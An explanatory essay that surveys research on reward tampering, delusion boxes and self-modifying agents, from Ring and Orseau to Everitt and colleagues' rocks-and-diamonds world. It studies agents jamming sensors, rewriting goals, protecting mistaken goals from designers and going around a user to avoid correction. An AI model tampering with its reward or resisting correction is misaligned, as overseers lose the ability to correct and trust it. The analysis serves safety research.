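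Mortality complicates the choice for the other agents. A goal-seeking agent may look for safety before it uses the box, and might hide, remove threats or negotiate to get it. The prediction-seeking agent has to choose between watching for danger, which means making some wrong predictions, and using the box to predict perfectly while blind to danger. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it has to stay intelligent to learn anything, but it gets no utility from surviving if nothing surprises it.

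### Valuing the world instead of the view

Hibbard replied that the mistake is computing utility from observations. For example, he cannot see or hear his dogs, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness and estimates it from his model of the world. He may later see and hear false things in a television film without changing that model, because he knows that films are make-believe.

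He therefore proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then computes utility from the state of the objects in that model. This would let the warehouse object counter learn what is in the bay without computing its utility directly from the camera image.

One of his examples is a guessing game. A hidden switch keeps its setting for four steps, then a coin toss decides the next one. At each step, the agent guesses where the switch will be one step later, and scores 1 if it is right. It sees the switch through a channel that it can overwrite at any time, and this channel is its delusion box. During a training period, the agent overwrites the channel for a step or two, then stops, and finds that the channel always returns to its earlier value. Something other than the channel must be storing that value,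 so the agent's model has to include a switch.

The utility function refers to this switch. If the agent keeps watching, it is certain to guess right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it permanently overwrites the channel, it soon has no idea where the switch is and averages 0.5. It can make the channel show whatever it has just guessed, but this adds no utility because, according to its model, the switch hasn't moved.

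The agent loses nothing by looking away briefly between coin tosses. Hibbard makes a similar point about entirely predictable worlds, where an agent that has learned an accurate model needs no further observations. His agents keep observing the world because they need the information. When they don't need it, they have no reason to use or avoid the box.

He also admits that he argues from examples and has no proof for agents in general. The designers have to describe what they value before the agent has built its model. They might write "1 when John Smith is healthy", and hope that the agent will come to represent John Smith and his health in a form that matches the description. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep looking. Hibbard thinks that designers know enough about the physical world to manage this. (He also argues that such an agent would not choose to rewrite its utility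 function, which is a separate matter from using the box.)

### A utility function that rewards delusion

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, simplify Hibbard's idea and identify a condition it requires. They divide the state of the world into the state of the agent's sensor, which may be falsifying the reward, and everything else, which they call the inner state. In chess, the inner state includes the position on the board.

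They prove in three lines that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility function depends only on the inner state. Two plans that lead to the same position on the board have the same utility, whatever they do to the sensor, so the agent gains nothing by changing the sensor. An agent that values winning positions will try to win. If changing the sensor can change the utility by at most ε, it can change the value of a plan by at most ε.

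But a sensor is part of the world, and a utility function over states of the world can refer to it. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is a function that takes the true result of the game and applies to it whatever the sensor is doing. If the agent jams its sensor so that it always reports 1, this function gives the resulting state a utility of 1 even if the agent has lost. The agent knows that it has lost and that its sensor is jammed, and it prefers things that way. So a utility function that depends on the world instead of on observations can still fail if it depends on the wrong part of the world. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his functions differ in spirit from theirs, though they think a similar argument applies to both.

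Even when a reward function is about the right part of the world, its designers must identify how the agent's model represents that part, and many agents' models are neural networks that people cannot easily read. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's designers write a reward function that takes the robot's beliefs as input and gives reward for the belief that the floor is clean. This prevents input tampering only if the function correctly determines from those beliefs whether the robot has done its task. If it treats the belief "the camera will show a clean floor" as "the floor is clean", the robot can earn reward with the speckled card while believing nothing false. The robot's beliefs must also include whether the floor is actually clean. A robot that has learned only to predict its camera images has no reason to keep track of dirt under a sofa if no future image could show it.

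### Learning the goal without faking the evidence

Everitt and Hutter also wanted to spare designers from writing a utility function by hand. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which it then tries to maximize. If a person rewards the agent for winning, for example, the agent takes this as evidence that winning has high utility.

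An agent like this can still cheat by faking the evidence. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess-playing agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, which scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to a perverse one, which scores a loss as +1. Both score the neutral position as 0. Losing without tampering is therefore worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But if it loses and also rigs its sensor to report 1, it will conclude that the perverse function is the true one, because only that function scores a loss as +1. The agent predicts this when choosing what to do, so it gives the plan a value of 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind, without further restrictions, behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser.

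Their remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. For each state that an action could lead to, the agent makes two forecasts of the reward it will receive, one from its model of the world, which includes the sensor, and one from its beliefs about the utility function. It may take the action only if the two forecasts agree. For a loss with a jammed sensor, the world model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but the beliefs about the utility function give that reward only a 1/3 chance, so the rule forbids the plan. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Opening the fridge may teach you whether there is any milk, but deciding to open it should not. If you had taped a picture of milk in front of your eyes, you would know in advance that you were going to see milk, so seeing it would be no evidence that there was any in the fridge.

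They prove that an agent that follows this rule values actions by their expected effect on the world, judged by its current beliefs about the utility function. They also built a toy version with twenty states, combining five conditions of the world with four of the sensor (accurate, inverted, stuck at the lowest reward, and stuck at the highest). The ordinary reward-seeking agent always jammed its sensor at the highest reward. The restricted agent chose only from the permitted actions, and under most settings these all left the sensor accurate.

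The rule can allow some harmless delusions, such as a sensor stuck at 0 where the reward would have been 0 anyway. The proof covers only an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, and it assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this agreement in general. In the toy version, the agent obtained matching beliefs from two states where the experimenters knew the sensor was accurate.

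### The message and what it refers to

Everitt and Hutter also noticed that the agent's list of possible utility functions might include a problematic one that values whatever the sensor reports. Every reward, tampered or not, is consistent with this function, so no experience can be evidence against it. They suggested that the agent might initially assign the function too little probability for it to matter.

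Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent may treat the sending of reward as its goal, and their argument rests on the same ambiguity. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter discuss an agent whose reward is a number it sees through a camera. Suppose the number is on a display, and we raise it when we are pleased with the state of the world. The agent can explain its rewards in two ways. Reward may depend on what the display shows, and therefore on whether we are pleased, or it may depend on what the camera registers. Both explanations predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the camera and the display.

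The agent can test the two explanations by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the display shows 0.5. It then receives a reward of 1, which counts against the first explanation and fits the second. No test could favor the first over the second, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

The agent also gives up very little by running the test if it plans far ahead. In an invented example, the agent normally earns 0.5 a day, gives the camera explanation a probability of only 10 per cent, and loses a day's work by running the test. On the test day it earns 1 if reward depends on the camera and nothing if reward depends on the display. Its expected reward that day is therefore 0.1 instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.4. But it also has a 10 per cent chance of earning 1 instead of 0.5 on every later day, an expected gain of 0.05 a day. This gain makes up for the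 loss after eight days, so the agent will run the test if it plans for a thousand days but not if it plans for only a week.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists the six assumptions behind the paper's conclusion and estimates how likely each is to fail. He supposes that at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions, and he deliberately makes his estimates generous to optimists.

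| Assumption | How it might fail | Cohen's odds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up explanations of how its environment works | It never considers where its reward comes from | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of such agents |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Designers make it pessimistic, or keep it close to imitating people | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
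| It has no strong bias towards the intended explanation of reward | It has only ever seen a small artificial world | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
| It can test the two explanations cheaply | It looks only a short way ahead | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Designers seal the agent and its operator in a room until each task ends | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
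| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one if winning is possible | No AI ever gets that far ahead of people | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

These are one researcher's judgements, and whether Everitt and Hutter's hope was reasonable depends on the third. Cohen concedes that it could easily fail for an agent that has only seen chessboards. "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating chess and a memory cell recording the result, so an agent like AIXI would strongly favour it. But he expects most useful agents to work in the real world and to have a detailed model of it already. Adding a camera or a memory cell to such a model takes few extra bits.

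The first assumption has drawn more criticism. An agent may understand exactly where its reward comes from and still not want it, just as a monk may realise that narcotics would feel better than meditation and refuse them. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to find out what produces reward in each game and pursue that. Having learned that this works, he argues, it would do the same elsewhere. His critics answer that a keen player also studies how a game awards points, but doesn't want points from cheating. This dispute doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. Cohen's example shows that trained agents must learn about reward to succeed, but not that they would still want it once they could get it without playing.

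Cohen doubts that remedies like Hibbard's can work in general. He argues that computing reward from beliefs about the world requires designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand, which nobody can do. This objection is too strong, because Hibbard's agents learn their own models. But the designers still have to specify what to look for in a model they haven't seen, and Cohen's doubt is more convincing on that point.

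He also doubts that replacing rewards with other evidence about the goal, such as human advice, would help much, since an agent can interfere with that too. He has more hope for quantilisers, which choose from the better-scoring actions that a person might plausibly take. But in an unfamiliar situation, a quantiliser may be so unsure of what a person would do that it counts almost anything as plausible, including an action that scores well because it is dangerous.

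One critic accepted that such agents might interfere with their rewards but could not see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. Under the last two, the agent could overpower people, but it also needs a reason to do so. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that the reason comes from the agent's goal of having its camera see a 1 for ever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make that less likely. Like the survival agent, it has a reason to protect its program, but it also has to protect its camera.

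## Agents that can rewrite their own goals

An agent with a delusion box falsifies what it sees but keeps its original goal. An agent that can edit its own program can also succeed without doing anything useful, by replacing its goal with one that it always meets. Whether it would do so depends on how it judges the replacement.

### A machine that has to prove its rewrites worthwhile

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

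The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's own initial code and its utility function. The utility function is typically the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove, for one after another, that

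u(rewrite now) > u(carry on unchanged)

Both sides use the machine's current utility function u. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the searcher.

Under this rule, the machine may reject a rewrite even if it would bring more reward than never changing. Suppose the machine expects 100 units of reward if it never changes and 110 if it makes a certain rewrite. Leaving its code unchanged for now lets it keep searching, so if it is likely to find a rewrite worth 120 soon, waiting is worth more than 110 and the inequality is false. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that any rewrite the machine accepts is better than waiting for another, provided that the machine's axioms are consistent. The value of rewriting now also includes the effects of what the new program does later, so the machine rejects a rewrite that would lead to destructive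 ones.

The machine can change one part of its behavior without proving what the rest should be. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that leaving is better than staying at home, and change its behavior only to that extent.

The method is also limited by Gödel's theorem. Any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine has to pass over improvements that it cannot prove. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a related difficulty in how such an agent reasons about its successors. An agent whose reasoning is too powerful becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while one whose reasoning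 is too weak cannot approve even obviously good ones.

The machine may rewrite its utility function, like anything else, only if it can prove that the new version is better according to the old function. A function that always returns 1 would normally fail this test, because the old function counts reward and a machine running the new one would have no reason to keep working for it.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

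*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will protect its utility function. If an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, the agent will later destroy the things it values now. An agent that can predict this will resist the change.

Omohundro doubted that such systems could be kept away from their own code. He argued that if a change would serve a system's goals, the system will try to get around any barrier to making it. Designers might give the system a revulsion to altering itself, but it could build a second agent to run the altered program. On his account, the system's goals are safe from modification only because the system does not want to change them.

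*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) also lists three exceptions. An agent might have the strange goal of maximising how long its stored utility function equals zero, which it could do only by changing the function. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory if it expected never to use them. Or it might add a desire for revenge. An agent that would lose by retaliating cannot make a believable threat, but if it comes to value retaliation for its own sake and its opponents can see this, they may leave it alone.

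*AI prediction case study 5* objects that Omohundro's general claim needs more assumptions than he states. If an AI could have any motive that a person can have, people should show the same drives, but mostly they don't. They do not maximise expected utility, and they seldom try to become more rational. This objection is stronger against a claim about nearly all advanced AI than against the narrower claim that an agent which does maximise expected utility will keep its utility function. The narrower claim is precise enough to prove or refute.

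### Three ways to judge a new utility function

Hibbard took a first step by proving that an agent will not modify its utility function if it judges the future by its current function and changes itself only for a strict gain. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked what happens without the strict-gain condition, and what happens to agents that judge the future differently.

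In their model, every action has two parts:

aₜ = (mₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here mₜ is a move in the world and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function the agent will use at the next step. To leave its goal alone, the agent chooses uₜ again. The environment responds to the move with a percept, which is everything the agent observes, including any reward. A utility function gives each history of moves and percepts a number from 0 to 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, as the vacuum cleaner did. (In another version of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly.)

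One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives a description of the board and a reward, and its utility function returns the latest reward. The designers hope that it will look for good moves. But a bug in the interface also lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Before deciding whether to type the command, the agent has to predict its future moves and score the results. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they do this:

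- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores every step with its present function, and predicts that its present policy will go on choosing its moves whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also scores every step with its present function, but predicts the moves that its altered self would make.

If h₁ is the history up to the end of step 1, h₂ the history up to the end of step 2, and so on, the values they give an action at step 1 are:

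- hedonistic: E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]
- ignorant: E_old[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]
- realistic: E_new[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

E_old averages over the futures that would follow if the present policy stayed in charge, while E_new averages over those that would follow if each new policy took over when the agent installed it. The ignorant and realistic formulas are otherwise the same.

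Suppose, for illustration, that the chess agent earns an average of 0.6 per step and γ is 0.9. A utility of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so honest play is worth 6. Suppose also that the agent can make the same good move now whether or not it switches to the new function. After a switch, it would no longer care which moves it made, and its play would earn only 0.1 per step by the old function.

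| Plan | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a good move and keep the present function | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Make the same move and switch to "always 1" | 10 | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent switches because the new function will score every step from now on at 1. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well after the switch, so it values both plans at 6 and might choose either. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the present move and 0.1 for every later one, so it values the switch at 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1/0.1) = 1.5 and declines.

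After the switch, the chess program still sends accurate rewards through an unaltered channel, but the agent no longer tries to earn them. This is self-modification without reward tampering, the reverse of the example with the vacuum cleaner's speckled card.

### The theorems and why they hold

Everitt and colleagues prove that for a hedonistic agent, the policy of installing, at every step, a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal in any environment. No utility function in the model can return more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this plan reaches that limit. The formula for the hedonistic agent assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. Correcting that assumption would not change the result, because the careless actions the agent takes after the switch also score 1.

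Such an agent might then care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, as Ring and Orseau's survival agent does, or it might be indifferent to being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

The theorem about ignorant agents compares two policies that make the same moves but differ in one self-modification. The agent's utility function and its predictions of what it will observe don't depend on how it has modified itself, and it expects the same policy to choose its later moves in either case. It therefore predicts the same future for both policies and values them equally, so an optimal agent may choose either.

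The danger is greater if a single action combines a useful move with a harmful modification, which the model does not allow. Suppose switching also let the chess agent earn 0.7 on its present move instead of 0.6. The ignorant agent would now value the switch at 6.1 and choose it over honest play, although it places no value on changing its goal. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. A rover that ignored how the damage would affect its future decisions might take the route into the rock because it was slightly shorter.

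An ignorant agent's model of the world might correctly describe how the agent could change its own code, but the agent will behave as if it didn't know, because its value function doesn't use that information.

If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, the theorem guarantees that every later policy it adopts will also choose optimal actions by that function. To see why, suppose that an agent choosing optimally picks a successor that would respond badly to some percept. The agent believes every percept has some chance of occurring, so the bad response lowers the expected value of picking that successor. Taking the same action in the world but keeping its current policy would have had a higher expected value, so the agent's choice was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The successor must therefore act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies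 to its own choice of successor.

This allows harmless changes. A chess agent that always opens with its king's pawn could delete its knowledge of other openings, which it will never need. It could also install faster code that plays the same moves. Designers might find it hard to forbid harmful changes while still permitting useful ones, so Everitt and colleagues did not write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function.

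The theorem also closes a gap in Hibbard's result, which depends on how the agent breaks ties. His agent stays as it is when a change would bring no gain. Under that rule even an ignorant agent would never modify itself, because it would see no gain in doing so. A realistic agent can break ties in any way and still make only harmless changes.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the effects of modifications and judges them by its present utility function. Neither condition is enough alone. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but does not anticipate the effects of modifications. A hedonistic agent would replace its goal even if it anticipated those effects perfectly, because it does not judge them by its present utility function. The Gödel machine meets both conditions, since it reasons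 about what its rewritten code would do and scores the results with its present utility function.

The theorem shows less than this might suggest. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well, because the realistic value function is by definition the expected utility the designers want. Their contribution is to show which value functions fail and why. They also warn that agents built to optimise a reward or utility at each step, as in reinforcement learning, will have the hedonistic incentive. But this warning concerns an idealised agent that knows exactly which actions will change its own code. They leave agents that have to learn this to later work.

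### Payments for changing and small mistakes

A realistic agent may still have good reason to cripple itself. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, the companion to their paper on the delusion box, Orseau and Ring (2011) introduce the Simpleton Gambit, a test of whether different agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered an extremely high reward, more than it could get in any other way, if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action.

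Suppose someone offers the chess agent a reward of 0.9 per step for ever if it turns itself into such a simpleton. Its present utility function counts reward, so it values the offer at 9 and honest play at 6, and it accepts. If the offer might be a trick that would leave the agent with nothing and unable to do anything about it, the agent should accept only if it thinks the chance of a genuine offer is above 6/9, or about 67 per cent.

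This does not contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem's model rules out the offer. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations cannot depend on how it has modified itself, so nobody can reward it for a modification. The same assumption excludes Omohundro's vengeful agent, whose opponents must see its new utility function to be deterred. His other two exceptions also fall outside the model, in which utility functions cannot refer to themselves and memory uses no resources. In Orseau and Ring's model, by contrast, the environment can read the agent's code but not alter it.

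The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may choose an action worth slightly less than the best one. They found that if such an agent can modify itself, the harm from a small error can grow exponentially.

With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can expect from any point onwards is 10. Suppose it ignores losses of up to 0.01. It may then accept a modification that will ruin everything from 66 steps ahead, because that loss is valued today at only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0095. An agent with the same tolerance that could not modify itself would do better, because it would choose again at the 66th step, when the loss would be valued at 10. The agent that modified itself has by then been replaced by a successor that does not count this as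 a loss. In general, if an agent tolerates errors of up to ε, the possible loss after t steps is ε/γᵗ⁻¹, capped at the most the agent could lose.

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. For example, if an agent's utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 in this setting. The ability to self-modify does not increase this loss, because the agent keeps its slightly wrong function and the error stays the same size. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every careless agent will decay this way. But no real agent always makes the best choice, so the proof for perfect agents is weak evidence that a real one would keep its goal for long, especially if it discounts the future heavily.

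### A stable goal and a false reward

Even an agent that never changes its goal can cheat if the goal depends on what it observes. In a footnote to their paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine would use the box too. Its usual utility function adds up the rewards it receives as inputs. If it can prove that programming the box to report 1 forever will raise that total, its rule for accepting rewrites does not prevent it from doing so, and its utility function stays the same.

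Schmidhuber had described something close to this himself. In "uninteresting environments", he wrote, a machine gets the most reward by becoming dumb, for instance when its task is to repeat, as quickly as possible, one action that activates its pleasure centre. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to save time. Each step would be provably useful by its original criterion. Any environment could look uninteresting in this sense to a machine that has found a delusion box.

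The chess agent can cheat in the same way. Suppose it learns to make the chess program report a reward of 1 at every step, whatever is on the board. Its present utility function returns the latest reward, so the realistic agent values this plan at 10 and honest play at 6. It will therefore tamper with the program that supplies its reward, even though it refused to give itself a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover this case.

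They reserve the word "wireheading" for such interference with rewards or evidence from outside, which they say is not a form of self-modification. The forum commenter who discussed the blue-pixel robot used the word in almost the opposite way. Omohundro's example falls between these two uses. His chess robot keeps an internal register of games won, and if its utility function is to maximize the register, it will increase the number without playing. The register is part of the robot, but the robot has not changed its utility function. Omohundro's remedy was to define utility by what the designers want to happen in the world.

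Hibbard's model-based utility functions follow the same idea, and his proof about self-modification implies that an agent would not replace such a function with one that let it delude itself. But the proof applies to any utility function, including one that counts false rewards or one that its designers specified badly. An agent would therefore also protect a bad goal from change, even when its designers want to correct it.

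Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may also want to rewrite itself so that it no longer learns. If its designers intend its utility function to change as it finds out more about what they want, those changes will usually count as losses under its present function. It may also remove any code that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because exploring tends to lower the utility it expects.

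## Rocks and diamonds: two kinds of tampering in one small world

Everitt and colleagues examine reward tampering together with resistance to correction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021). In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a board of squares, and its reward at each step depends on what is in the goal area. In one version, the agent can change what the reward function rewards. In another, it can put fake diamonds in front of the camera that the reward function relies on.

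### Tiles that set the reward

The reward function is a short formula:

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The parameters Θ_diamond and Θ_rock are the rewards that the function gives for each diamond and each rock. Each parameter has its own tile on the board, and stepping on the tile switches the parameter between +1 and −1. The tiles represent a reward program on a computer that a capable robot might be able to reach.

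The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended setting is +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. In the 2019 paper, the agent starts with this setting. To see how an agent responds to correction, suppose instead that the designers swapped the two numbers by mistake, and that the board has one diamond and two rocks.

| Setting | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Diamond only | Two rocks only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
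| Initial, by mistake | −1 | +1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Intended | +1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Tampered | +1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last three columns give the reward per step once the objects are in the goal area. An agent that delivers two rocks under the mistaken setting is reward gaming. A reward maximiser can get more reward by stepping on one tile, which makes both parameters +1, and then delivering all the objects. This earns it 3 points a step, but the user would score the result at −1. Correcting the initial mistake would not stop the agent, because it could step on the other tile to get from the intended setting to the tampered one.

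### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse these worlds with causal influence diagrams, which extend a tool that Howard and Matheson described in 1984. A diagram has nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, round nodes are events, and diamond-shaped nodes are the rewards whose sum the agent tries to maximise. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Each event's possible outcomes have probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it.

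Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the positions of the agent and the objects afterwards, Θ₂ the parameters afterwards, and R₂ the reward that follows. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

- intended: A₁ → S₂ → R₂
- tampering: A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The agent uses the first path when it pushes a diamond into the goal area and the second when it steps on a parameter tile.

An agent has a reason to tamper with a node only if the node lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. This is because the agent can influence only what is downstream of its decisions, and gains only if that influence reaches a reward. Designers can therefore look for the unwanted path and change the agent's objective to remove it.

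If every path from a node to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent can benefit from that node only by learning from it. For example, it might wipe its camera lens to see better, but it gains nothing by making the camera show one thing instead of another. Everitt and colleagues do not count a motive to learn more as a tampering incentive.

A diagram can rule out a motive to tamper but can't prove that one exists, because a path shows only that an action could affect the reward, not that it would raise it. Suppose the only parameter tile on the board changed the reward for a rock from −1 to −5. The arrows would be the same, but the agent would gain nothing by stepping on the tile. It would also gain nothing if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that standard agents "may" have an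 incentive to tamper.

We can prove that an agent has a motive to tamper only if we know how much reward it could get with and without tampering. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives such a proof for a reward maximiser with an action called REWIRE, which fixes all its later rewards at a single value. The proof assumes that even half this value exceeds any reward the agent could get legitimately, so rewiring beats every plan without tampering. A real agent may gain less from tampering or risk failing at it, so whether it has a motive depends on the size of those gains and risks.

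### Scoring the future with today's reward function

The remedy is to have the agent predict where the objects will be and score those predictions with the present parameters, just as the pixel counter used today's get_reward(). Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function, and trace the idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Over several steps, the two objectives are:

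- standard agent: R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …
- remedied agent: R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

The agent's first action cannot affect Θ₁, because Θ₁ was in place before the agent chose. If the board starts with the intended setting, the agent scores a plan to tamper and deliver everything at −1 a step and a plan to deliver only the diamond at 1, so it leaves the tiles alone.

This requires the agent to apply the reward function to situations it has only predicted. In the tile world, its designers can give it the formula and tell it which tiles hold the parameters. In a real system, the reward function is usually a program that the agent could run on its predictions, if the program can read the agent's representation of the world.

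Many agents use a similar-looking design that does not work, in which they learn to predict rewards from the ones they have received, then plan with those predictions. If such an agent happens to cross the tiles a few times, it may learn that rocks bring high rewards afterwards. The more accurate its predictions become, the more clearly they will show that tampering increases reward. Running the present program avoids this, because that program assigns no reward for a later change to itself.

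### Going past the user or around

At each later step, the remedied agent will use whatever reward function it has by then, so its aims can change over time. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency. Their aware agent allows for such changes when it plans, like the realistic agent that played chess, while their unaware agent ignores them, like the ignorant agent.

Suppose the board has the mistaken setting, which gives reward for rocks. A user stands on the shortest route to the rocks and will correct both parameters if the agent passes. The agent has ten steps left to collect reward after its delivery if it takes this route, and nine if it goes around the user. Suppose also that a corrected agent could deliver the diamond just as quickly.

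| Plan | Value to the aware agent | Value to the unaware agent |
|---|---|---|
| Go past the user | 10 × (−1) = −10 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Go around the user | 9 × 2 = 18 | 9 × 2 = 18 |

The aware agent foresees that the user's correction would make it deliver the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1 per step, so it goes around the user and gathers rocks. The unaware agent expects to gather rocks whatever the user does, so it takes the shorter route. The user corrects it on the way, and it then delivers the diamond.

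The aware agent's motive corresponds to this path:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The path through A₂ may give the present agent a motive to control its later self's goal, not just to gain information. The diagram treats the later self as another agent because the later action may serve a different reward function. The unaware agent believes that A₂ will serve Θ₁ whatever happens to Θ₂, so the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ carries no useful information in a diagram of its beliefs, and removing that arrow breaks the path.

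The unaware agent accepts correction but doesn't seek it. If the route around the user had been shorter, it would have gathered rocks. It also does nothing to prevent accidents, and will walk over a parameter tile on its quickest route even if this reverses its goal. Designers could add a penalty for stepping on the tiles, but it's unclear whether they can specify such penalties reliably in more open-ended settings.

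An unaware agent can also cause something its user cannot undo. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent whose reward function values every diamond equally. The agent can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop, and it knows that its user will want no more than a million. It starts the process anyway because, under its current reward function, each diamond after the millionth still adds reward. The user can change the reward function later, but by then neither the user nor the agent can stop the process.

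These results depend on three assumptions. First, the parameters must affect the world only through the agent's later actions, which rules out offers like the Simpleton Gambit. Second, the present reward function must score the objects on the board, regardless of the parameters' later values. Third, the agent must predict well enough to recognise which plan scores highest under its present reward function.

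The unaware agent needs a further assumption, that training does not make it aware. Two common learning algorithms may differ here. After an action, each adjusts its estimate of that action's value towards one of these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)
- SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s′, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in the new situation s′. Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, whereas SARSA uses a′, the action the agent actually takes. If an agent behaves badly after its goal changes, a SARSA agent can learn to avoid whatever caused the change. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that SARSA may naturally produce aware agents and Q-learning unaware ones.

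### The remedy in trained agents

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes an experiment in a version of this world inspired by *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players push words around to change the rules. The rule at first rewards diamonds, but the agent can push a word so that it rewards rocks, which are more plentiful. A standard agent soon learned to do this. An agent that used the current rule did not, and it was much better at collecting diamonds, although the standard agent received more reward.

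The second agent learned one value function for the number of diamonds in the goal area and another for the number of rocks, rather than planning with an explicit model of the world. It maximised whichever one the current rule called for. If it accidentally pushed the word, it would switch to rocks. The experimenters had already separated the two possible goals for it and told it which words set the rule, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that must work this out themselves.

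*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a safeguard for agents that learn both their estimates of reward and their value functions. When a reward differs enough from the agent's prediction, the safeguard trains two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without. It then uses the agent's current estimates to score how each copy behaves. The agent learns from the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

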